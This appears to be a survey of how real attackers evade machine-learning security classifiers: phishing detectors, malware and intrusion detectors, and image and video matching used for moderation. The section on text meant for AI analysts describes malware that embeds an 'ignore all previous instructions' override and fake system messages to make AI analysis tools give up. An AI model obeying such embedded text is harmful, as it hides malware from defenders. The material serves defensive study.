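Other detectors take a screenshot of the page and compare elements such as the logo with a list of well-known brands. If the page resembles PayPal's but its address doesn't belong to PayPal, the detector flags it. If the page resembles no brand on the list, the detector treats it as harmless, because flagging every such page would block much of the web.

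Copying a brand closely makes a phishing page easier for the detector to recognise, but departing from the brand makes the victim more likely to notice. The phisher can also imitate a brand that isn't on the detector's list, such as the victim's employer, since a list of popular brands won't include most employers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time*, the security company Barracuda found a criminal toolkit that works out a victim's employer from their email address and uses a live screenshot of the employer's website as the background of a fake login page.

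### What got past a commercial detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals use the methods common in research papers. Those methods rely on the model's gradients, which show how its score responds to each small change in the input. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no case caused by an adversarial example of this type. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to compare pages with known brands.

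In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and left them for experts to check. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined 100 of the others and found tricks that phishers had known for decades. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives counts for eleven tricks. They add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. The most common was writing the impersonated company's name in a different style of lettering (25 pages), followed by blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, 13 left out the logo, 12 used a different logo, 11 stretched the logo and 8 had a patterned background. These tricks defeated only the visual comparison, and other parts of the detection system identified the pages.

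Judging by this sample, real phishers are content with visible changes. But the sample came only from pages the detector was uncertain about. The experts would never have seen a page that it confidently judged harmless, which is the result a phisher who computed gradients would have aimed for. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove there are no such attackers, and call for forensic methods that could detect them. By May 2026, little had changed in the related field of network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients.

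Their account of Facebook's spam detection gives one reason gradients might not help. The system has four layers, each with a mix of machine learning and other techniques. The top layers stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict depends on several layers and doesn't come back at once, a spammer may not learn which layer caught him, or that a model was involved at all. A laboratory attack that fools one network would also have to get past the layers above it.

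Another reason is the number of queries that evasion can take. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past detectors whose workings they couldn't see. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* lists four teams with the full score of 70, which they reached with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000, though they knew something about the detectors' internals. The team in last place used 110,222 queries and scored 3.

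Of the top entrants, the team with 608 queries submitted first and the team with 320 submitted last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. Researchers usually rank attacks by the number of queries, which would make the 320-query entry the best, but a criminal who pays for his time might prefer the quicker method. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for cost estimates in the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning published at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found only three that gave a figure in dollars and none that counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence which works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues' advice to test against the best-informed attacker suits a claim about the worst case, but it may not help a company decide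 what to fix first.

### Whether victims notice

A phishing page that gets past a detector does little harm if it fools no one. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested whether people are fooled by real pages that had passed the stricter threshold of a company's visual detector. They recruited 126 people through social media for a "Website Content Perception Survey" and never mentioned phishing. Participants saw 20 screenshots, 18 of phishing pages and two of genuine ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each showed a webpage of a popular brand.

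Participants rated the phishing pages about 4 on average, and the first five about 4.5. Those with a strong interest in IT rated the first four pages much like others did and became more sceptical only in the second half. Participants who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than those who didn't.

The ratings may overstate the danger. Someone could agree that a crude copy of the Netflix page shows "a webpage of a popular brand" without being willing to type in a password. The researchers also put the most convincing pages first, to avoid arousing suspicion, so the later drop in agreement could come from worse pages, growing suspicion or both. Most of the hundreds of pages the company supplied were poorly made, whereas the survey deliberately included good ones.

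Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, took the opposite approach and told participants that the study was about spotting phishing, expecting this to show people at their best. They paid 470 people in the United States to judge 15 screenshots each. Half of the participants saw genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The others saw genuine pages, phishing pages that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector, and real evasive pages from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

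| Phishing page | Judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51 |
| Altered in the laboratory: extra images at the foot, a visible password or a new background | 50–56 |
| Altered in the laboratory: typing errors | 85 |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63 |

People overlooked a new background, even though it changes far more pixels than a few misspelt words do. Few of those who recognised an altered phishing page mentioned the alteration unless it was in the text. Three of the four changes therefore don't make victims more suspicious, but misspelling does. It works well for spammers, who face only a content constraint, but gives away a phishing page, which must also look real.

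Participants spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so evasion may have lost the attackers some victims. The comparison is loose, however, because the evasive pages covered only eight of the study's 15 brands and different people judged the two sets. Participants were also worse at judging pages of brands whose sites they reported visiting often, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to overconfidence. Results from the 2023 survey had also suggested that people judged familiar brands less accurately.

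*From ML to LLM* (2024) describes PhishOracle, a tool that generates altered phishing pages, many of which fooled both detectors and people. A detector built on a language model that also reads images was fooled less often, though some pages still got past it. The altered pages are content-preserving, since the researchers started from existing phishing pages and kept them working. A real phisher would not have to keep any particular page and could discard those that victims recognised.

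A phisher can also show the detector and the victim different things. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues delayed the logo on phishing pages so that it appeared gradually, from top to bottom or from blurred to sharp. Detectors whose timing is public take their screenshot after about two seconds. When a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, two leading detectors caught none of the pages, though they had caught all of the originals, and a third, which uses a language model, caught 30%. A fourth, which compares the whole page, seemed to resist the attack, but the team traced this to a quirk that an attacker could easily get around.

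In a study with 247 participants, people generally noticed a difference only when elements took more than three seconds to load, and they trusted 70% of the altered pages. The detector could wait longer before taking its screenshot, but web pages take 7.2 seconds to load on average, and a victim may have typed in a password by then. The team proposes a browser extension that searches the page's code for elements designed to appear late.

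## Malware that must still run

A malicious program has to run and do its harm, such as encrypting files for ransom, stealing passwords or sending spam from the infected computer. Unlike a phishing page, it doesn't have to convince its victim. In the 2018 classification, this is a payload constraint, a kind of content constraint that may not involve human perception. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the attacker's action space could include every program that compiles and delivers the payload.

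An attacker can choose from a very large set of malware files that still work. Some virus writers encrypt the harmful part of a virus and give each copy a different decryption routine, so two copies can look quite different and still do the same thing. Companies therefore often deploy statistical detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. Such a detector may still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or route files to the right expert after they have done damage.

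### Features and files

Many detectors first compute a list of numbers, called features, from a program's file, and a model then classifies the program from that list. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, checks for many possible components, such as particular web addresses or permission to send text messages, and records a 1 for each one the app contains and a 0 for each one it doesn't. The feature space is the set of all such lists, and the problem space is the set of actual files.

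An attacker who alters a digital picture can set every pixel to any value he likes, so a harmful change on paper is also a harmful picture. Software is different. Many programs may share one list of features, and other lists may match no working program at all. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, express the gap as

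φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here z is the original program, x is its list of features, and φ is the procedure that computes features from a file. T is the attacker's alteration of the program, and δ is the feature change the attacker wanted. η represents the side effects, which are the other feature changes that occur because the altered program must still work.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, show with a three-feature detector how a side effect can cancel an attack. The same thing happens in this toy detector, which computes

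score = −0.5a + 1.0b + 1.0c − 0.6

and raises an alarm if the score is above 0. The value of a is 1 if the app contains a popular harmless component, b is 1 if it contains a known criminal web address, and c is 1 if it contains code for decrypting text. The original app has only the web address.

| Version | a | b | c | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | alarm |
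| Address removed from the list of features only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | no alarm |
| Working app with the address encrypted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | alarm |
| Working app with the harmless component added | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | no alarm |

No working app matches the second row, although it looks like the best attack, because an app that hides the address needs code to recover it. The change in the last row also affects one feature, yet the component might add thousands of lines to the app. The number of features that change is a poor measure of how much of the file has changed or how hard the change was to make.

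### What a working altered program needs

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that anyone who designs such an attack should state.

- *Available transformations*: the changes the attacker is able to make. Someone who has only the finished app may find it safer to add code than to remove any.
- *Preserved semantics*: the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on a set of tests.
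- *Plausibility*: a person who inspects the altered program should take it for a real one.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: the attack must survive any automatic cleaning that the defender does before the model sees the file. For example, if the attacker adds a permission that the program never uses, the defender can ignore it.

Preserving semantics is the only constraint that always applies, because a program that no longer does harm is useless to its author. Plausibility matters if an analyst examines the code before the damage is done, whereas a victim who installs a fake game sees its icon and screens but not its code. When plausibility applies, the input must be both content-constrained and non-suspicious, like a phishing page. How much cleaning the attack must survive depends on the defender.

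Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an altered program that still works can evade the detector only if some feasible change to its features does so. This claim is narrower than the argument that robustness to small changes is a necessary first step, because "feasible" refers to the limits of real programs, not to a norm. The converse also requires that the attacker can produce a real file with any feasible list of features, which is possible for pictures but rarely for software.

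They then attacked DREBIN by copying pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so the malicious part would keep working. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, their program evaded DREBIN and took a few minutes on average to alter an app. It also evaded Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly over the features so that an attacker has to change more of them.

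Scano and colleagues doubt that attacks of this type preserved the malware's behavior as well as their inventors claimed. The copied pieces bring many other components with them, and the resulting app often crashes or cannot be built. Many earlier researchers checked only that an altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can pass that test even though it no longer does any harm.

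Scano and colleagues ran the original and the altered app on a real phone, performed the same actions in both, and compared error logs and calls to the Android system. They judged that few apps altered by Pierazzi and colleagues' method still worked. Their own method makes smaller changes and discards any that stop the app from building. It fooled four research detectors at high rates with few queries, and roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal, a website that runs many commercial scanners on a file.

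So the payload constraint is harder to satisfy than earlier success rates suggested, but it doesn't protect the detectors. Scano and colleagues' test is stricter than earlier ones, though it monitors only selected system calls and misses behaviour that the simulated user never triggers.

### Features that depend on each other

Other researchers still alter feature values directly but forbid combinations that could not occur. Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic records that a connection carried 4,000 bytes in 10 packets, an average of 400 bytes per packet. An attack that lowers only the average to 250 produces an impossible record, because 10 packets averaging 250 bytes carry only 2,500 bytes. To send 4,000 bytes at that average, the attacker needs 16 packets, which may also change the connection's duration.

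*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists such rules for several kinds of data. Its botnet data, which records traffic from computers under criminal control, has 360 rules that link features and 324 features that the attacker can't change. One rule for its malware data is that the recorded number of system functions a program uses can't exceed its total number of imported functions.

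The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of existing attacks, which ignore the rules, and of a search that tries to cause a wrong answer, keep the change small and keep the record valid at the same time. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Data and model | Existing attack, rules ignored | Existing attack, valid records only | Search that respects the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
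| Botnet traffic, neural network | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, random forest | 13.0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Malware, random forest | 52.0 | 0 | 39.3 |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 11.3 | 8.5 | 31.9 |

On the botnet network, the ordinary gradient attack fooled the model every time but never produced a valid record. The other search succeeded every time, so a researcher who ran only the gradient attack and counted only valid records might have wrongly concluded that the model was secure. Simonetto and colleagues then retrained models on valid attacks, which cut the search's success rate to 0.8% on cybersecurity data but only to 85.2% on loan applications.

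A valid record may still not correspond to any working program, because the rules cover only the relationships that the researchers thought of. Simonetto and colleagues also limited the total change so that the attack would be "imperceptible". It isn't clear who would notice a larger change, since nobody compares a botnet's feature list with an earlier version.

### The case against counting changed features

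Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar objection in 2018. They knew of at least two papers that trained neural networks to withstand a limited number of changes to a malware file's features (a limit in the 0-norm). They found it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious program or care how many of the defender's features they changed, since malware authors think about those features only when it helps them.

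Some studies of real systems also start from a finished malicious program. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) defend this by arguing that writing malware and fooling a model require different skills, so different people may do the two jobs. That is a reasonable argument for starting from a given program but not for limiting the changes, and they reject such a limit. They say that in image research, a person decides what the altered picture shows and may notice heavy noise. Malware is malicious if it does harm, and a file with 100 altered bytes need not be more conspicuous than one with 10. They still count altered bytes to measure how vulnerable a model is and to compare defences.

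A limit on how many features an attacker may change would make more sense if each one were hard to change. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect detector can be useful when it relies on features that are hard to alter. But the number of features changed is a poor guide to the difficulty. Copying one component from a harmless app can change dozens of features at once, while a single feature might record behaviour the attacker needs.

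### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Sydney company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get malware past Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. It had analysed how the product turned files into features, and found that adding certain harmless text to a malicious file greatly changed the file's score while leaving the program itself unchanged. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight Cyber reported success with all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

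CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security notice, gives the reported bypass rate as approximately 85% and says Cylance's internal tests found 50%. The method took little effort, and the notice warned that unsophisticated attackers could use it on any malicious program they had.

Cylance patched the product on 21 July, three days after the announcement. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to make it harder for any one feature to dominate the score. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop that text from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed such attacks, and advised companies to keep other kinds of detection alongside machine learning.

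The attack closely resembles adding harmless words to spam. Skylight Cyber could add as much text as it needed without affecting what the malware did, so a limit on the size of the change would have been irrelevant.

### Gmail's file classifier

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, attacked a different part of a detection system, the step that identifies a file's type. Gmail first searches an attachment for signs of known malware, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner for that type. For some types, Gmail relied on Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't look for malicious PDFs.

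The researchers assumed full access to the model, which was realistic because Google had published Magika and Gmail was using the same parameters. Changing 5 bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files, drawn from 113 types, when the altered files did not have to work. Preserving each file's format and function raised the number to 13 bytes for 90% of files from seven common types. The comparison is rough because the two sets of files differ, but requiring the files to keep working seems to have made the attack only slightly harder.

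Getting malware through Gmail took more than fooling Magika. The team did it with one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already failed to detect. They also had to evade older file-type detectors and remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The message arrived, and the file opened correctly on a version of Linux. On other systems the recipient might have to restore the ending, which some would be unwilling to do.

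The researchers then looked for a defence that would keep an attacker from using the published model against Gmail's private one. The simplest was to train a new private copy. With 10 bytes changed, attacks developed on one substitute model fooled the private copy only 35% of the time, but an attacker who trained several substitutes could regain most of the lost success rate. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it used 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it used 15-byte changes.

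Their final defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small, replaceable secret such as this key.

The 20% is not an upper limit, because an attacker can change more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes fool the defended model if there are enough of them, and they say that an attacker with the key and parameters, or with a very large number of queries, could still succeed. They aimed only to make sure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system. They present the case as one in which a real attacker would have had good reason to use gradients, though they don't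 report that any criminal did.

### Text meant for AI analysts

Some security teams now use language models to help examine suspicious programs, and malware authors have begun to include text meant to manipulate those models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample that contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The sample looked like an unfinished component or an experiment, and the instruction failed against some of the language models Check Point tried. According to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*, Check Point's own AI system labelled the file malicious and pointed out the attempted manipulation.

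SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more developed example, a program that gives an outsider access to an Apple computer. It contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text, designed to make an AI analyst abandon or refuse its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. Paganini (2026), in an article also titled *macOS.Gaslight*, reports that somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal on 22 May and that scanners which examine files without running them had not detected it when the article was written. This doesn't show that the fake messages worked, since conventional scanners don't follow instructions in text.

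If the fake messages make the AI tool give up, the malware author gains time even though no model has labelled the program harmless. The adversarial-example game describes this attack poorly, as Gilmer and colleagues warned it would whenever an attacker has another way to reach his goal.

The need to keep the payload working hardly limits the use of forged error messages aimed at an AI analyst, because the malware's author can add them without changing the harmful code. But legitimate software has little reason to contain such messages, so a person or a simple rule that finds them can reasonably flag the program as suspicious.

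### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's network traffic and alerts staff to possible attacks. Intruders face a payload constraint too, since their traffic still has to break into a machine or carry stolen data out. They also get much less feedback than a malware author, who may be able to test files on a copy of the antivirus product. The alerts go to the defender's staff, so an outsider usually sees neither the model's score nor its decision.

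For this reason elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), who reviewed research published since 2022 in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, consider attacks that depend on queries largely impractical. They also stress that a change has to survive the conversion from traffic to features. In their experiments, regularly retraining the model on new data made gradient attacks less effective, even when the new data contained no gradient attacks.

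*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls white-box access to the gradients "highly unrealistic" in network intrusion detection but assumes it as a worst case. Across about 2,200 configurations, neural networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and reducing the number of features generally helped too. The attacker could change the features directly, so the results don't show how many of the attacks could be carried out with real traffic.

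ElShehaby and Matrawy do accept that some attacks are potentially viable, and they consider those that need no queries the most practical. Without queries, an intruder might make random changes to his traffic, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar data and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the real one. The CERT Coordination Center's 2019 notice on Cylance also mentioned some evidence that models remained relatively easy to deceive despite the structure of network traffic.

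Simonetto and colleagues' attack succeeded 100% of the time against the botnet-detection neural network, the strongest result of this kind. It shows that links between features don't protect a model by themselves. However, the attack required knowledge of the model, and nobody turned the altered records back into traffic. The same search succeeded only 5.4% of the time against the random forest trained on the same data.

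## Banned and pirated images whose content must survive

A pirated film or a banned picture has to reach viewers who can still tell what it shows, whereas malware only has to run. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate, a harasser and a troll who all work under this constraint. All three succeed if the platform's software wrongly lets an upload through. They differ in how freely they can choose the content and in what their viewers want.

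The pirate who streams a paid boxing match can't substitute a different one, but his viewers are on his side.

The harasser posts intimate images of one particular person to neutral viewers. Gilmer and colleagues class this attack as content-preserving because he has specific pictures that he wants to post. A harasser who uses AI tools to generate fake nude images only has to keep the victim recognisable, which makes his attack content-constrained. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where users request such images, cites case studies suggesting that the victims are increasingly people the users know.

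A troll wants to get objectionable material onto a social media service, and any such material will do. If the software blocks one picture, he can try another.

A platform can compare uploads with a list of known forbidden items, which may stop the pirate and a harasser who reposts an old picture. A new picture isn't on the list, so a classifier or a person has to judge what it shows. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which major platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse, can't detect material that isn't on its list, as *CaseLinker* (2026) points out.

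### How matching works

*Do You See What I See?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of code that a matching system can compute from a file. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces an entirely different code. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike. The system counts two images as a match if the number of positions at which their codes differ, called the Hamming distance, is within a set limit.

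*MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, uses a perceptual hash called pHash to find duplicates. pHash converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps 64 of the broadest patterns and writes 1 for each one whose strength is above the median and 0 for the others. Fine detail has no effect on the resulting 64-digit code, so mild compression or resizing changes few digits or none.

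A much smaller hash shows why the limit is hard to choose. It divides a picture into a 4-by-4 grid and writes 1 for each of the eight brightest squares and 0 for each of the eight darkest. If the banned picture shows a dark-haired person in a white shirt, standing left of centre between a bright sky and dark ground, its code, row by row, is 1111 1011 0100 0000.

| Upload | Code | Distance from the banned picture |
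|---|---|---|
| Banned picture, compressed again | 1111 1011 0100 0000 | 0 |
| Banned picture with a white caption in the bottom right corner | 1110 1011 0100 0001 | 2 |
| Banned picture, mirrored | 1111 1101 0010 0000 | 4 |
| Innocent photograph of an empty landscape | 1111 1111 0000 0000 | 2 |
| Innocent photograph of someone else standing right of centre | 1111 1101 0010 0000 | 4 |

With a limit of 0, the system makes no false matches but misses the captioned and mirrored copies. A limit of 2 catches the captioned copy but also blocks the landscape. A limit of 4 catches all three copies and blocks both innocent photographs.

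Longer codes separate images better, but the trade-off remains. In the MONET collection, images whose pHash codes were at a distance of 2 were copies that people couldn't tell apart, and those at a distance of 4 were copies with slightly different resolution or colour. At higher distance limits, pHash began to group unrelated images with a similar layout.

False matches also increase with the size of the list. If each comparison has probability p of a false match and the list holds N items, an innocent upload produces Np false matches on average. With ten million items and a p of one in a billion, that is 0.01 per upload, or 10,000 false matches for every million innocent uploads. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to set strict limits, even though these let more altered copies through.

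### Tests of altered copies

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured this trade-off for 21 image-matching methods. They work for a company and wanted to trace where images came from, which is the same task as finding banned copies. They took 2,000 product photographs from a list of 98,985 images, altered them in many ways and searched the list for the originals. They set each method's matching threshold to allow about one false match in ten million comparisons.

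PDQ, a 256-bit perceptual hash from Meta, detected 49.5% of the altered copies. Neural network methods did better, and the best detected 75.5%. Nearly every method handled compression, resizing and changes of brightness or colour, but they differed on cropping. When the team kept only the central 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, while SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copies, did so 98% of the time.

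The software did even worse when the copy was placed at half size on top of a different photograph. The best method found 58% of the originals and the perceptual hashes found none. A viewer would easily recognise the smaller picture.

The team also tested attacks that nobody would notice. An attacker with full knowledge of a neural matcher could defeat it on all 100 test images by changing each pixel by at most 2 out of 255. PDQ was harder to defeat, with 22% of images escaping at a limit of 2 and 97% at a limit of 8. On video, subtle changes made with knowledge of two neural matchers defeated both on every clip but didn't affect the perceptual hashes. A small visible crop, which requires only an editing program, defeated most of those hashes on a typical clip.

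The limit on false matches depends on how the platform treats near-copies. Shops often sell the same design in several colours, and Kazempourradi and colleagues exclude such pairs from the false matches in their main results. When they included them, they had to tighten the limits so much that every method detected less than a quarter of the altered copies. Checking whether small details lined up didn't help much, because two versions of one design share those details. A news site's picture and a banned picture from the same scene might cause similar trouble.

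Better tolerance of cropping also made false matches easier to cause. By changing pixels by at most 4, an attacker could make 60% of unrelated pictures match a chosen item with SSCD, and 87% with the method that detected the most altered copies. With PDQ, the attack worked on only 6% of pictures, even with changes of up to 16. Someone could use this attack to make a platform block innocent pictures.

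*Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a way to protect neural matchers from small perturbations without retraining. It warns that this robustness doesn't necessarily extend to other changes, and the protected SSCD handled cropping and rotation worse than before. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap in an MNIST classifier. The paper also checks whether a matcher is harder to evade only because it accepts more pairs. One version of PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, with or without the protection, so its resistance to evasion was meaningless.

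*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports a more favourable result for PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. All three were notably robust to attackers who could only query them and who had realistic limits on the number of queries and on how much they could distort the image. The distortion limit suits an attacker who wants a clean-looking copy, but it doesn't apply to a pirate whose viewers accept a thick border.

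### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Facebook's software didn't recognise the broadcast as violence. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice president, explained that the company had too few examples of such events to train a classifier, and that flagging everything similar could overwhelm its reviewers with harmless video-game streams.

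Once Facebook had the original, it hashed the video so that its systems would automatically remove uploads that looked similar, according to its *Update on New Zealand* (2019). In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users posted them. Of the copies Facebook found, matching therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could see them, though the true share was lower if other copies escaped notice. Facebook later put the total at 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

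Rosen attributed the missed copies to the number of versions in circulation. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct ones. A core group of users kept editing the video to defeat detection, but many others altered it without meaning to. They filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screen, or copied a version that a website had already cut and reformatted. Some wanted to promote the killer, others were curious, and others wanted to condemn him.

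A large share of the missed copies may therefore have come from people who weren't trying to fool the system, though Rosen gave no breakdown. Intent hardly matters to the defender, because recording a screen with a phone shifts, tilts and recolours the whole picture either way. These changes are easy to see, but the video still showed what the viewers were looking for.

Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack as well, which could identify copies whose pictures had changed too much for image matching. It shared the 800 versions with other companies through a joint database. This reactive defence worked for copies of versions that Facebook had already found, but a new version might get through until the company added it to the list.

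The more recent tests suggest that some screen recordings have become easier to match, but not with every method. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' simulation, one Meta method that compares individual frames by their PDQ codes found none of the originals, while another, which combines information across the clip, found 99%. When the video was placed inside a larger one, no method found more than 20%. Raising the soundtrack's pitch by two semitones cut the success of Chromaprint, a widely used audio matcher, to 1%.

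### Films and songs on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with a database of works that copyright owners have supplied. In 2016 a user called Thuy Pham tried to get the film *Clueless* past it by placing the whole film inside a 360-degree video, which lets viewers look in any direction. Tubefilter's *Movie Pirates Try To Game YouTube's Content ID With 360-Degree Videos* (2016) describes how the film filled the screen when the video opened. Viewers saw the larger scene around the film only if they turned away.

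Gilmer and colleagues cite this case to show how far a real attack can depart from a small perturbation. Most of the uploaded picture had nothing to do with the film, so its distance from the original would be huge by any measure, yet viewers lost almost nothing.

Other uploaders speed up an episode, lower the voices, mirror the picture or cover it with digital snow. Lifehacker reports that the critic Mike Rugnetta considers these edits superstition, since YouTube has invested heavily in recognising copyrighted works. Viewers can't easily settle the question, because they see only the uploads that survived and don't know which would have survived unedited. Uploaders were still using such methods in 2025, when The New York Times reported research that found pirates had cropped films and manipulated footage to evade detection (summarised in GigaLaw's *Illegal Copies of Movies on YouTube Create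 New Challenges for Studios*).

In *Adversarial attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019), researchers first checked that Content ID recognised the original songs, then uploaded versions with calculated changes to the sound. Content ID didn't recognise the altered versions. The changes had to be larger than those that fooled a smaller service, AudioTag. Random noise had to be three times as large as the calculated changes, measured by the max-norm, to have the same effect.

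Calculating the change therefore preserved more of the sound quality, which matters to people who want to enjoy the song. But a pirate doesn't need to find the smallest possible change if listeners will accept a sped-up song or a little noise.

### Disguised pornographic advertisements

Matching can't stop someone who has new pictures, so platforms also use classifiers that detect nudity or violence in general. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied how advertisers evade these classifiers, using about 4.04 million images they collected from two Chinese social media sites, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. Both sites ban pornography, but advertisers post it there to promote sex apps, gambling sites and other illicit products.

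Like the troll, the advertisers need the picture's content to survive. It has to remain sexually appealing, and viewers also have to be able to read the web address, account name or QR code on it. The team built a detector based on these two requirements. It looked for text or a QR code, located any people in the picture, and examined each person separately to reduce the effect of noise elsewhere. It then kept the images that at least one of four existing detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, had missed.

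This produced 4,353 disguised images. The table shows how many used each type of disguise. The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several types.

| Disguise | Share of images (%) |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9 |
| Part of the picture covered | 34.8 |
| Rotation | 24.9 |
| Blurring | 19.0 |
| Changed colours | 3.7 |
| Overlaid texture, such as brickwork | 3.0 |
| Transparency | 1.0 |

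People could easily see the changes, but each of the four detectors caught only between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% of the images got past all four. These rates overstate the detectors' weakness because the team had left out every disguised image that all four caught.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues also searched the collection for images that evaded all four detectors with almost invisible changes. They found none, even among images that carried no advertising. To check that their own detector could find such images, they used a standard laboratory method to make 200 that fooled Yahoo's detector, and it caught 196 of them. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of editing tricks instead of calculating a perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues later reached a similar view of phishing pages.

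The advertisers had some reason to reuse a picture that worked. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were differently disguised versions of a single picture. The advertisers also had to disguise their contact details, since filters can read text in images. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes the team found, but those codes still worked in WeChat, the messaging app the customers used.

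The study covers a few months on two sites, and its findings may not hold elsewhere. A small check of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six disguised advertisements. Yuan, Tang and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China gives advertisers more reason to hide what they post. If so, visible disguise could spread wherever filtering becomes stricter.

### When a person reviews the upload

A person can see through most of these disguises, so the attackers depend on reviewers checking the upload too late or not at all. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted disguised images. On Weibo, 399 of 472 such accounts were still active.

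Platforms rely heavily on viewers to report uploads, and whether viewers do so depends on whether they want the upload to stay up. People watching a pirated boxing match won't report it. Neutral viewers might report an intimate picture, but the victim may not learn of it until many people have seen it. Nobody reported even the Christchurch broadcast while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended, and Facebook handled that report under slower procedures because the user hadn't chosen the category for suicide.

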